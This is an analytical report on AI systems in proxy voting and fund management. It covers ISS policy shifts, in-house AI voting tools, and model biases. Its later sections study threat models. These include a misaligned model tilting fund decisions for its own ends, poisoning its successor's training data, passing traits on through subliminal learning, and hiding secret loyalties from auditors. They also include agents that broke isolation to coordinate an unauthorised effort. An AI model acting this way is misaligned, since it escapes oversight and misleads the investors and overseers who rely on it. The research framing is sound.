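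The biggest investors are more independent. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. ISS supported over 70% of shareholder proposals in the 2016 and 2017 seasons, while four of the largest asset managers supported between 14% and 33%.

Hu and colleagues also found that funds were much more likely to vote by hand when a meeting was contentious, such as when an adviser opposed management or an activist investor sought board seats. Many of the votes that a change could swing are therefore the ones people look at most carefully. But if the change removed a warning, the meeting might look routine and get less attention.

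### ISS drops a rule

On 11 February 2025, ISS announced that it would stop considering directors' gender, race and ethnicity in its recommendations for American companies. The change applied to reports published from 25 February, according to BCLP's *Pullback on consideration of board diversity by ISS, BlackRock and Vanguard* (2025). Until then, ISS's benchmark policy was to recommend voting against the head of the board's nominating committee if the board lacked gender diversity, according to Okapi Partners' *Significant Update from ISS and Glass Lewis on Board Diversity Policies* (2025). This one decision changed the advice to every client that used ISS's benchmark or one of its ready-made specialty policies. Clients with their own diversity rules could presumably keep them.

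Average support for re-electing American directors reached a five-year high of 94.2% that season, according to Diligent's *U.S. Board Director Support Soars to Record Levels* (2025). But share prices had also risen strongly, which makes investors more content with boards, and BlackRock and Vanguard had relaxed their own diversity policies. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of ISS's edit.

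The effect would be hard to see in the national average anyway. If the edit spared one director in every hundred a negative recommendation, and each of them gained 20 points of support, the average for all directors would rise by only 0.2 points. A better study would follow the directors whom ISS would have opposed under the old rule and compare how its benchmark clients and other investors voted on them.

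ISS's support for other proposals has changed even more. In the S&P 500, it backed 46% of shareholder proposals on social issues in 2024 but only 15% in 2025 and 13% in 2026, according to *Staying Alive*, by Carter, Carlock and colleagues. The proposals also change from year to year, so the drop isn't purely due to a change in ISS's standards.

Companies and investors knew about the diversity edit before it took effect, and law firms explained it to their clients within days. A developer that updates a model's weights might cause a similar shift in votes without knowing it, so nobody could announce the shift.

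### AI replaces the adviser

In January 2026, while outside proxy advisers were under political and legal pressure, JPMorgan's asset managers stopped using them for votes at American companies. They switched to Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) says the tool gives recommendations to portfolio managers, so people still have the final say. Nobody outside the bank seems to know how often the managers overrule it.

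Published figures for the assets involved range from about $4 trillion to more than $7 trillion because they cover different sets of assets. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives about $4 trillion for J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the business that made the change. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* gives over $4.5 trillion for a larger division that also manages wealthy clients' money, and the $4.8 trillion in Lux and colleagues' paper probably refers to the same division. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, gives more than $7 trillion in "client assets", a term that usually includes money a bank holds for clients without managing it.

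The $4 trillion figure is the most suitable, but it still overstates the value of the shares Proxy IQ helps to vote. It presumably includes bonds, cash and foreign shares, and the tool covers only American companies.

Wells Fargo, which manages about $2.5 trillion, also announced a switch to an internal system later that month. Smaller investors can buy similar help. Broadridge, a company that distributes ballots and processes votes, is developing an AI tool that extracts the relevant facts from companies' meeting papers, with a reported accuracy of 95% before human review. The tool makes no recommendations, so Lux and colleagues expect investors using it to form their own views. But if reviewers miss some of the errors, every investor using the tool will base its views on the same mistakes.

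On 23 September 2026, Glass Lewis merged with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analysis. *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026) reports that the combined company plans to link investment analysis, sustainability data and voting on one platform. A single change to that platform could then affect both a fund's opinion of a company and its vote at the company's meeting.

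JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Glass Lewis do not appear to have disclosed which AI models their voting tools use, or how much of the work a language model does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any two of these tools use the same model weights.

### How language models vote

Lee and Souther tested Meta's Llama 3.3, a language model released in December 2024, on 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. The model read each proposal, the shareholder's supporting statement and the company's reply, and recommended a vote for or against. It agreed with ISS on 71.7% of the proposals. When they added the relevant ISS guideline to the prompt, agreement was 75.0%.

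Lee and Souther credit the guideline with the improvement, but the two percentages cover different proposals. The second test left out 619 proposals for which ISS had no guideline. In the first test, the model had agreed with ISS on only 42.8% of those. Without them, agreement in the first test is about 75.6%, so adding ISS's guidelines did not bring the model closer to ISS overall on the same proposals, although it may have changed individual votes.

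ISS supported 74% of the proposals, so a program that always answered "for" would have agreed with it 74% of the time. Without the guidelines, Llama supported about 87% of them, judging by the paper's figures. Support among shareholders averaged 31%. A model this favourable to shareholder proposals would have been a poor substitute for the voting teams at large asset managers.

If newer models are also influenced more by their built-in leanings than by the rules in the prompt, a client's custom policy would protect less against a change in the model's weights than it seems to. But the prompt did have some effect. When the researchers told the model to act as a fund manager instead of an analyst at a proxy adviser, agreement fell from 75.0% to 72.2%, so at least 130 recommendations changed.

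The researchers had also set the model to give the same answer every time it received the same prompt. A vendor may well do the same, since clients want consistent votes they can explain. All clients with the same policy would then get identical recommendations. DX Research Group's tests showed that trading agents' choices vary much more.

Ordinary chatbots are less consistent. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in past board elections in which activist investors had challenged management. They repeated the questions at different times and from different places, and a chatbot changed its recommendation at least once in 38% of the elections.

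The chatbots backed management 37% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for Gemini to 41% for Perplexity. ISS had backed management in 56% of such contests, and management had won 59% of the contests in the study. The study comes from Kekst CNC, a communications firm that advises companies in these fights and so has a commercial interest in the subject. It also used finished contests, so the chatbots could have seen the results. They evidently didn't just copy those results, or they would have backed management more often.

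More than half of the chatbots' answers cited the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis as a deciding factor. An investor who replaces a proxy adviser with a chatbot may therefore still follow the adviser indirectly, and a change to ISS's policy could influence investors who have never been its clients.

AI doesn't have to favour activists. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of AI, a set of statistical models that don't read text. They trained it to recommend whichever outcome would raise the share price more in the days around the vote. It recommended support for shareholder proposals less often than ISS and Glass Lewis did, particularly for environmental and social ones. Share price returns were about 1 percentage point higher when the result of a close vote matched its recommendation. Whoever chooses the goal of such a system can shift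 its votes across thousands of companies.

### Do in-house tools spread influence?

JPMorgan's decision took a large client away from ISS and Glass Lewis. If many other firms also left and wrote their own policies, one adviser's edit would change fewer votes. Paul, Weiss expects customised policies to make votes less predictable.

But firms with different policies can depend on the same model. Estin and colleagues expect most small and midsize investors that want AI support to use widely available chatbots, and even large firms' own tools to rely on one of the major language models. A few developers would then have most of the influence over how models interpret the policies, even though many investors set them. Nobody can say how far this has gone without knowing which models firms use.

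ISS has not lost much influence so far. Carter and colleagues found that in 2026, S&P 500 pay packages that ISS opposed received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, compared with 26 points in 2025. These figures are not adjusted for differences between the packages, and ISS opposed fewer packages in 2026, which may have been the worst ones.

### A hypothetical close vote

Suppose the clients of one AI model hold 20% of the votes cast at a company's meeting. All of them back management, which is on course to win 55% to 45%. An update to the model then switches 60% of these clients' votes to the other side. That moves 12% of all votes, and management loses 43% to 57%.

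A smaller change would have been enough. Management has 5 points more than it needs, and 5 is a quarter of 20, so it loses if more than a quarter of the clients' votes switch. In general, if management expects M% of the votes and the clients hold S%, the share of clients that must switch is just over:

(M − 50) / S

The table applies this formula to other cases, again assuming that all the clients backed management at first.

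| Management's expected support | Clients hold 5% of votes | Clients hold 10% | Clients hold 20% | Clients hold 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Over 40% must switch | Over 20% | Over 10% | Over 5% |
| 55% | Too few votes | Over 50% | Over 25% | Over 12.5% |
| 60% | Too few votes | Too few votes | Over 50% | Over 25% |
| 70% | Too few votes | Too few votes | Too few votes | Over 50% |
| 92% | Too few votes | Too few votes | Too few votes | Too few votes |

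A 12-point swing is about half the effect Malenko and Shen estimated for a negative ISS recommendation on pay. The assumption that the clients hold 20% of the votes is less realistic. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold only slightly more than that at S&P 500 companies, and no public evidence suggests that investors who together hold so many votes follow one AI model.

Most votes are also not close. The average director at a Russell 3000 company received 95.4% support in 2026, and the average pay package 92%. Environmental shareholder proposals averaged 16%, so most would fail even with another 12 points. BlackRock reported in 2019 that nearly a quarter of shareholder proposals had been decided by 10 points or less. That share is probably smaller now because support for environmental and social proposals is so low.

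A swing can matter even if it doesn't change the result of a vote, though. Say-on-pay votes are only advisory, but companies often change how they pay executives when opposition exceeds 20%, which researchers generally treat as a sign of serious discontent. A 12-point swing would raise opposition to the average pay package from 8% to 20%.

Companies often require approval from a large majority of all existing shares, including those whose owners don't vote, to amend their founding documents. Cooley reports that proposals to remove such requirements received 77% support on average in 2026, but only 57% of them passed. A software fault that stopped clients from sending in their ballots would hurt one of these proposals as much as if those clients had voted against it.

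Malenko and Shen cite research finding that shareholder proposals that narrowly passed raised the share price by 1.3% to 2.4% compared with ones that narrowly failed. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a difference of $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion.

### Why votes differ from trades

Arbitrage can limit a fall in a share's price, but it can't limit a swing in votes. Each vote counts the same however many others go the same way, and nobody profits by voting the other way. A hedge fund that noticed the error usually couldn't buy shares in time to vote, because only people who owned shares on an earlier date, typically weeks before the meeting, can vote. It could still campaign to persuade other shareholders.

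Timing matters much more for votes. A faulty update affects only the ballots that clients fill in while it is active. If the 3,000 meetings that Proxy IQ covers were spread evenly over the first half of the year, a fault lasting four days would affect about 66 of them. In practice, it would affect many more in late spring and few in the autumn. Both an attacker and anyone checking the model before an important vote would know the dates in advance.

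Voters also have some time to correct mistakes. Shareholders can generally replace a vote until the voting deadline, and most Glass Lewis clients in the study by Hu and colleagues had their ballots submitted three days before it. After the meeting, the result normally stands. Shareholders can remove a director at a later election, but they can't easily undo a completed merger.

Companies publish vote totals soon after a meeting, and American mutual funds must disclose their votes once a year. An outsider could use these records to look for funds that suddenly changed their votes in the same direction. But the funds' votes from the spring 2026 season weren't available until September.

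## Could a misaligned model use this for its own ends?

A *misaligned model* pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. Suppose a widely used model came to favour companies that build data centres, because more data centres would allow more copies of it to run. The funds that follow it might each hold slightly more shares in those companies and side with the companies' managers slightly more often. The companies would then find it a little easier to raise money and expand, although no fund had decided to help them.

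This worry rests on four claims:

1. Copies of one model have the same dispositions, so they can lean the same way without exchanging a message.
2. An update can bring a new disposition to every client.
3. At each fund, a small tilt looks like ordinary judgement.
4. Many small tilts together give influence over companies.

No model is known to have steered funds for its own ends. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because few funds let a model decide alone and a small tilt would be easy to miss. For now, the evidence comes from experiments on related behaviour.

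### Do copies of a model favour the same shares?

*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 427 large American companies. For each company, a model read equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and for selling, all predicting a 5% price move, and had to choose whether to buy or sell. The researchers repeated this ten times, shuffling the arguments, and scored how lopsided the answers were, from 0 for five buys and five sells to 1 for the same answer every time.

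Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 in every sector, so two copies of it would have agreed about most companies. GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.48, which is closer to chance than it looks, because ten coin tosses would score about 0.25 on average.

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. But the score doesn't depend on whether the model bought or sold, so it shows only that the model was more consistent about large companies. There is better evidence that the models prefer one investment style over another. When given one argument that a recent price trend would continue and another that it would reverse, all six models chose the reversal more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them.

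The models also often kept their preferences despite contrary evidence. Most changed their choice less than 60% of the time, even when the opposing arguments included a predicted move of 15% and the supporting ones only 5%.

*Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, did record the direction. It presented balanced evidence to five models whose weights anyone can download. Llama 4 Scout bought in about 81% of its decisions and Qwen3-8B in about 79%, while Gemma 4 12B and a Mistral model split almost evenly. A vendor that replaced Gemma with Llama could therefore unintentionally make its product more likely to buy for every client at once.

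Both studies made models choose between buying and selling when the evidence for each was exactly balanced. Real evidence seldom is, so a model's bias would change fewer decisions in practice. The models tested are also small or old by late 2026 standards.

Models from different developers may even lean the same way. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar trades. They suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: models with overlapping training data may detect the same features, or training models to give answers people like may push them towards similar responses.

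Other experiments found more variety. In *TrustTrade* (2026), agents running on GPT-4o-mini traded very differently depending on their data sources and how much reasoning they did. *Quant-Arena* (2026) compared strategies from nine models. The models' stock rankings had an average correlation of 0.47, but their lists of top 75 stocks overlapped by only 6.1% on average. Even the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.94, overlapped by only 35.6%.

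A model's clients are unlikely to own the same portfolio, but a tilt toward one company doesn't require them to, because small extra purchases of its stock add up even across very different portfolios.

### When is a lean an aim?

The results of these experiments could all come from bias with no goal behind it. Lee and colleagues suspect, for instance, that models have firmer views on large companies because their training text contained more about them. Such a bias can move as much money as a deliberate plan, but it doesn't adapt when people try to counter it, so a vendor's correction works until the next update.

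A model with an aim could work around the correction. To do so, it would have to know that it is advising a real fund rather than taking a test, that other copies are advising other funds, and that their combined answers could affect whether it achieves its aim. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which suggests that a model could acquire part of this knowledge. She also warns that agents reacting alike could worsen market stress if their objectives have drifted from the original ones.

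The model would also have to pursue the same result under different mandates. It might recommend a data-centre company to one fund for its growth and to another for its steady income. For a fund that isn't allowed to own the company, the model would need another method, such as voting against a rival's merger. A simple bias towards technology shares wouldn't produce that vote. Researchers could test for such an aim by giving copies of one model many different mandates and checking whether their decisions all help the same party.

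Each copy normally sees only its own client's request, so it would have to guess what the others are doing. Copies with the same weights might guess well, since each could assume that the rest reason as it does. But in the European Central Bank's simulation, copies with the same instructions guessed differently. If every copy had the same fixed preference for one kind of company, each could act on it without guessing.

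Models coordinate much better when they can communicate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during a test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined a single unauthorised effort. Some risked failing their own task to help the group.

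That is good evidence that hundreds of agents can work towards a common end that nobody gave them, but it is weaker evidence about funds. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which left investigators a record, and they were mainly trying to pass their test. Copies that advise separate funds would have to coordinate without exchanging messages.

### How could a model influence its own update?

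A model can't update itself by advising funds. But AI now writes much of the leading laboratories' code. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter of the advocacy group Secure AI Now, points out that agents work with broad permissions on the research and infrastructure that will produce the next models. An agent preparing training data could add examples that present one kind of company favourably, and an agent writing the training software could change which answers earn a reward.

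Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists poisoning the training data of future models and planting hidden flaws in code to help future misaligned models among the ways a model could do serious harm. According to NDTV (2026), the company expects narrowly targeted bad behaviours that come from deliberately poisoned data to be especially hard to catch. A preference for a few companies would be among the narrowest of these behaviours.

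METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an outside assessment of what AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do early this year. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Secretly altering an update is a different act, but it would also require getting past the company's monitoring. METR expected agents' abilities in this area to grow substantially within months, so the assessment may already be too reassuring. METR also let the companies redact information and withdraw without public notice.

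Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is.

A model might also pass on a trait without planning to. Developers often train new models partly on text that existing models wrote. In *subliminal learning*, a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's output picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the text is unrelated to it. Early experiments transferred simple preferences, such as a fondness for owls, through lists of numbers.

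In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more complicated behaviour. They adjusted a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it could win only by cheating. They then trained a student on 100,000 sequences of numbers written by the teacher. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the cheating adjustment tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

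Another of their experiments more closely resembles a tilt towards particular companies. The teacher answered in French if a request contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. After training on the teacher's numbers, which included no names and no French, the student answered in French for 23.5% of requests with a woman's name and none with a man's name. A student can therefore learn part of a rule about when to behave differently. If the rule concerned a company's name, most test questions would not trigger it.

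In both experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which contain more information than the text alone. A developer has those probabilities for its own models, but someone who only publishes text on the web can't supply them. Text alone was enough in a simpler test. A student trained on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters improved its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

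Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that this is a dependable way to pass on a trait. In their experiments the transfer occurred with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

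Both findings matter for funds. Developers probably train all the weights in a major update, while the successful transfers in *Beyond Owls* used LoRA. Vendors also write their own system prompts, which might switch off a trait the model acquired under the developer's prompt.

Other work suggests the effect depends less on a particular setup. Most experiments use a teacher and student with the same starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences for trees and colours also passed between small models with different starting weights, training data or designs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separated the effects of the teacher and the data, and found that the teacher determined the direction of the transferred behaviour while the data determined its strength.

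A defence may also be possible. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for a change in the student's weights that recurs across different datasets from the same teacher. This let them find and suppress a transferred trait without knowing in advance what it was. They tested the method on preferences for animals, so it may not work as well on subtler traits.

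It is much easier to show that an update can introduce a disposition by accident. GPT-4o's flattery reached users this way. A news report reposted by Webull describes a similar fault at Anthropic, where a bug in the training data caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it should only have learned to flag. Anthropic said it caught and fixed the problem during training.

### Would anyone notice the tilt?

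Park and colleagues changed a model's general attitude to buying by adjusting one value inside the network while it ran. When they moved Qwen3-8B from its usual optimism to a neutral setting, it switched from buy to sell on both JPMorgan Chase and the chipmaker Nvidia, given the same evidence. Its written explanations also gave more weight to the risks.

They then had the model research the latest earnings calls of 417 companies. With the neutral setting, the emphasis on bad news was 88% higher in its searches, 41% higher in the passages it chose to read, and 74% higher in its final memos. A portfolio manager who checked such a memo would find real quotations and a sensible argument, but couldn't see which searches the model would have made with a different setting.

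Ordinary performance tests wouldn't help much either. Across all five models and seven standard tests, no score changed by more than 1.6 percentage points.

Park and colleagues also tried telling the model in its system prompt to be pessimistic. The effect of this instruction faded as they lengthened the text from about 550 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the internal adjustment kept its effect. If a client uses an instruction to cancel out a model's lean, the instruction may therefore work on short questions but weaken on long reports.

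However, this adjustment changes how the model treats shares in general and can't single out a company. Someone with access to the running model's internals also has to make it. It shows that a model's bias can change while its abilities stay the same, but it doesn't show that a model could bias itself towards data-centre builders.

Experiments with hidden objectives come closer to that. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour one politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. The models showed this favouritism in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and at most 1% of those about another politician.

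Auditors who could only question the models did badly. Five methods found nothing when the auditor knew that a model might have a secret loyalty, even when the auditor also knew what would trigger it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on the three main models. Checking the training data worked much better. Another model could pick out the planted conversations, though less precisely when they made up only about 3% of the data. Funds and vendors rarely have access to a developer's training data, so they usually couldn't do this check themselves.

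*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test using 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. An automated auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

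The auditor did best with behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation. With chat alone, it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. A slight preference for some shares would presumably be even harder to identify, because a single recommendation to buy isn't suspicious.

These audits may overstate the difficulty of finding a hidden objective, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, and a stronger auditor might find more. They may also understate it, because the auditor knew that every model was hiding something. In both studies, people had deliberately given the models their objectives, so the results give little evidence of how often training produces a hidden aim by itself. That is the weakest part of the case that a misaligned model might steer funds for its own ends. Unintended leanings are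 well documented, but no experiment described here found a model that had developed its own aim for the companies it recommends.

### Is it worth a model's trouble?

A misaligned model would gain little from steering a modest number of clients, because its lasting effect on share prices would be small and most shareholder votes aren't close.

Trading also looks like a slow route to power. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the eight ways Anthropic thinks a model might prepare a later catastrophe. They include copying itself out of the company's control and distorting decisions in major governments, but none involves investment funds. A model that could tamper with its successor's training would probably have quicker ways to gain power than steering funds to make data centres slightly cheaper to finance.

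A misaligned model could still prefer a slow method if people watch the quicker ones closely. This one requires no break-in, because clients have asked for the advice and carry it out themselves. But developers replace models often, and a tilt that takes years to affect what companies build would have to survive several updates. The model would need successors with the same aim or some way of passing it on. An unintended bias could persist without either if each new model learns it again from similar training text.

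Competition between products should also limit a tilt, since clients drop advisers that perform badly, but the protection depends on the tilt's size. Suppose a €100 million fund puts an extra 0.1% of its money into a favoured company, whose shares then lag the rest of the portfolio by 10 percentage points over a year. The fund loses €10,000, or 0.01% of its value, and nobody changes supplier over a loss that small. With fifty such positions, the loss would be €500,000, or 0.5%, which a careful client might question.

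A tilt might even improve results at first. If many clients buy the same shares, their purchases push the price up, and the earliest buyers show a profit. If the shares later do badly, all the clients lose together, so a client who compared results with another user of the same product would see nothing unusual. Poor returns are even less likely to reveal tilted votes, because a fund's performance rarely depends on how it voted on one director.

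## What could a vendor or an attacker do with this power?

A vendor can tilt its clients' decisions even if the model isn't misaligned. It has its own commercial interests, and it can edit a system prompt in minutes.

### What a vendor might want

A vendor might be tempted to raise its own share price. Google sells access to Gemini, and its parent company, Alphabet, is among the largest holdings of many funds. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so these developers' models also assess their investors' shares. Suppose the $100 billion company were a vendor and its clients bought $2 billion of its shares. With a multiplier of 1, its value would rise by about $2 billion, and an executive who owned 1% of it would be $20 million richer on paper. But a suspicious client would probably check the model's assessment of the vendor's own shares first.

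Favours for a vendor's customers or products would attract less attention. In a June 2026 letter (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026), seven members of Congress warned the US securities regulator about AI agents "programmed to prefer particular financial products". A vendor that is also a broker has an even simpler motive, because brokers usually earn more when customers trade more. It might not need to recommend anything, since agents in DX Research Group's tests hardly mentioned fees when the reminder about them was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt.

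An owner with political aims could have the model mark companies down for their diversity programmes, or for drilling for oil, and recommend votes on the same basis. A government could also order a vendor to exclude certain companies. In November 2020, President Trump banned Americans from buying shares in companies that the Pentagon had linked to China's military. Index providers such as MSCI and FTSE Russell dropped some of those companies, and funds that tracked the indexes had to sell. That order was public, but a government could also forbid a vendor to tell its clients about such an order.

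### Defaults that a vendor can defend

Suppose a vendor wants to help a chipmaker that is one of its biggest customers, and the chipmaker's main rival has a lot of debt. An instruction to mark down the rival would be embarrassing if it leaked. The vendor could instead take one point off the score of every company whose debt exceeds three times its annual profit. The rival would lose a point, and so would many companies the vendor doesn't care about. The rule may even be a good one, and nobody could tell from reading it whether the vendor chose it out of prudence or to please a customer.

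The role a prompt assigns to the model can have a similar effect. In *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3,575 company filings in nine roles, with negative scores meaning a bearish view. As a "risk manager", the model gave an average score of −0.303 overall and −0.355 for energy companies. As an investor that can only buy shares, it gave property companies +0.327. A vendor could easily justify asking for a risk manager's opinion. But the extra penalty for energy was small compared with the general pessimism, so assigning a role is a crude way to target one industry.

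Even a vendor that chooses a neutral setting can change its clients' trades. Park and colleagues adjusted two models that leaned towards buying so that they bought and sold about equally often when the evidence was balanced. This changed 29.6% of Qwen3-8B's decisions and 32.5% of Llama 4 Scout's. A vendor that made the same adjustment could truthfully say it had removed a bias, even though the change led its clients to sell shares.

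Choosing which sources a model uses can steer its conclusions, even if the prompt contains no opinion. In February 2025, Grok's prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An investment vendor might exclude reports by short sellers, who bet that a company's share price will fall and publish criticism of the company, because they profit if readers believe them. That concern is reasonable, but short sellers have also exposed real frauds.

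### Do models follow a vendor's hints?

Most of the evidence comes from shopping. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a travel website. The system prompt suggested, but didn't require, favouring a few sponsoring airlines. The models could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at roughly half the price, and 18 of them chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

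*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models, most of which the original had not tested, and found the same tendency. For one old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. If models treat funds as wealthy customers, they may readily recommend products with high fees, but nobody seems to have tested this.

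People often follow such recommendations without noticing the slant. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did, and only about 22% of those participants noticed any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, roughly halving the effect above the 20% expected by chance. A portfolio manager with millions at stake would presumably be more careful than someone choosing a free book, but a trading agent that needs no approval doesn't have to persuade anyone.

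AI companies have mostly kept paid content separate from their models' answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed official policies as of May and found no publicly documented system that auctions places inside a model's generated text. ChatGPT's advertisements appear below its responses, and Perplexity doesn't let companies pay for a place among the products it shows. But AI companies need revenue. Quartz reported that OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion more than it earned in a year.

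Models might favour their makers without any instruction. In the word-association tests of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), they overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives instead of competitors'. *Value Leakage* (2026) found no such favouritism in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, whose forecasts of whether language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035 didn't change when the post they were reading tagged OpenAI. Neither paper's tests involved shares.

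### Political slant

Musk has publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as birth rates and left-wing violence, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI alignment methods could serve censors. Grok also writes Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie had four models compare 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, with a particular bias towards economically right-wing politicians.

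Musk, the owner, may not have ordered this. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians and found that Grokipedia made conservatives sound more conservative and the most liberal politicians sound more liberal. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 had shifted to the right by 0.172 on the study's scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without his money, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to rule out modest favouritism, but a model that writes about each politician the way their supporters would could produce the same pattern without any order from Musk.

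The effect of government pressure is just as hard to isolate. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models 145 political questions. Chinese models refused more often and gave more inaccurate answers than models from elsewhere, and the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. They caution that their comparison can't prove regulation caused the difference. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. They found differences between models from different world regions, but also among American models. A fund that replaces one American model with another may therefore change the political slant of its research without intending to.

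### Loyalty to one person

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why this could be dangerous. Seizing power illegally has always required help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems take over their work, a leader needs fewer willing people. If the systems are secretly loyal to that leader, an institution could rely on them for years without knowing about the loyalty. Loyal systems that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on.

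Investment firms also depend on people who can refuse, such as an analyst who disagrees with a recommendation or a committee that asks for better reasons. A shared model that writes the analysis could weaken this check at many firms at once. But control of some portfolios is worth far less than control of an army. Someone able to plant a secret loyalty in a leading model would probably have larger aims, and any effect on investments might be incidental.

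In the closest real case, users noticed in July 2025 that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had identified xAI as its developer and was aligning its answers with the company's views. If so, nobody ordered the behaviour. A model could similarly infer that it should favour its developer's investors.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that company leaders and states are the most likely to plant a secret loyalty in an AI. It also argues that a planted loyalty should be easier to catch than misalignment that arises by itself. One person is unlikely to corrupt every developer's model, so rival models can check one another. Auditors can also test for loyalty to particular people, and the post estimates that only about 25 people are a high priority for such tests.

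Both defences would be weaker for investment advice. Models that nobody has tampered with often give different advice about the same share, so a small bias in one model would look like ordinary variation. A list of names helps less than it seems to, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors seldom exposed a loyalty even when they knew whom it favoured. Planting a precise loyalty can be hard, though. One of Lamerton and Roger's cruder models also favoured other politicians in 19% of tests, mainly politicians similar to the intended one. A crude attempt to favour one carmaker might likewise help its competitors.

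### What holds a vendor back

A contract can require a vendor to announce prompt changes and disclose conflicts of interest. A $2.1 trillion fund can negotiate these terms, whereas a customer of a brokerage app usually has to accept the standard ones. Even a strict contract helps only if the client can detect a breach.

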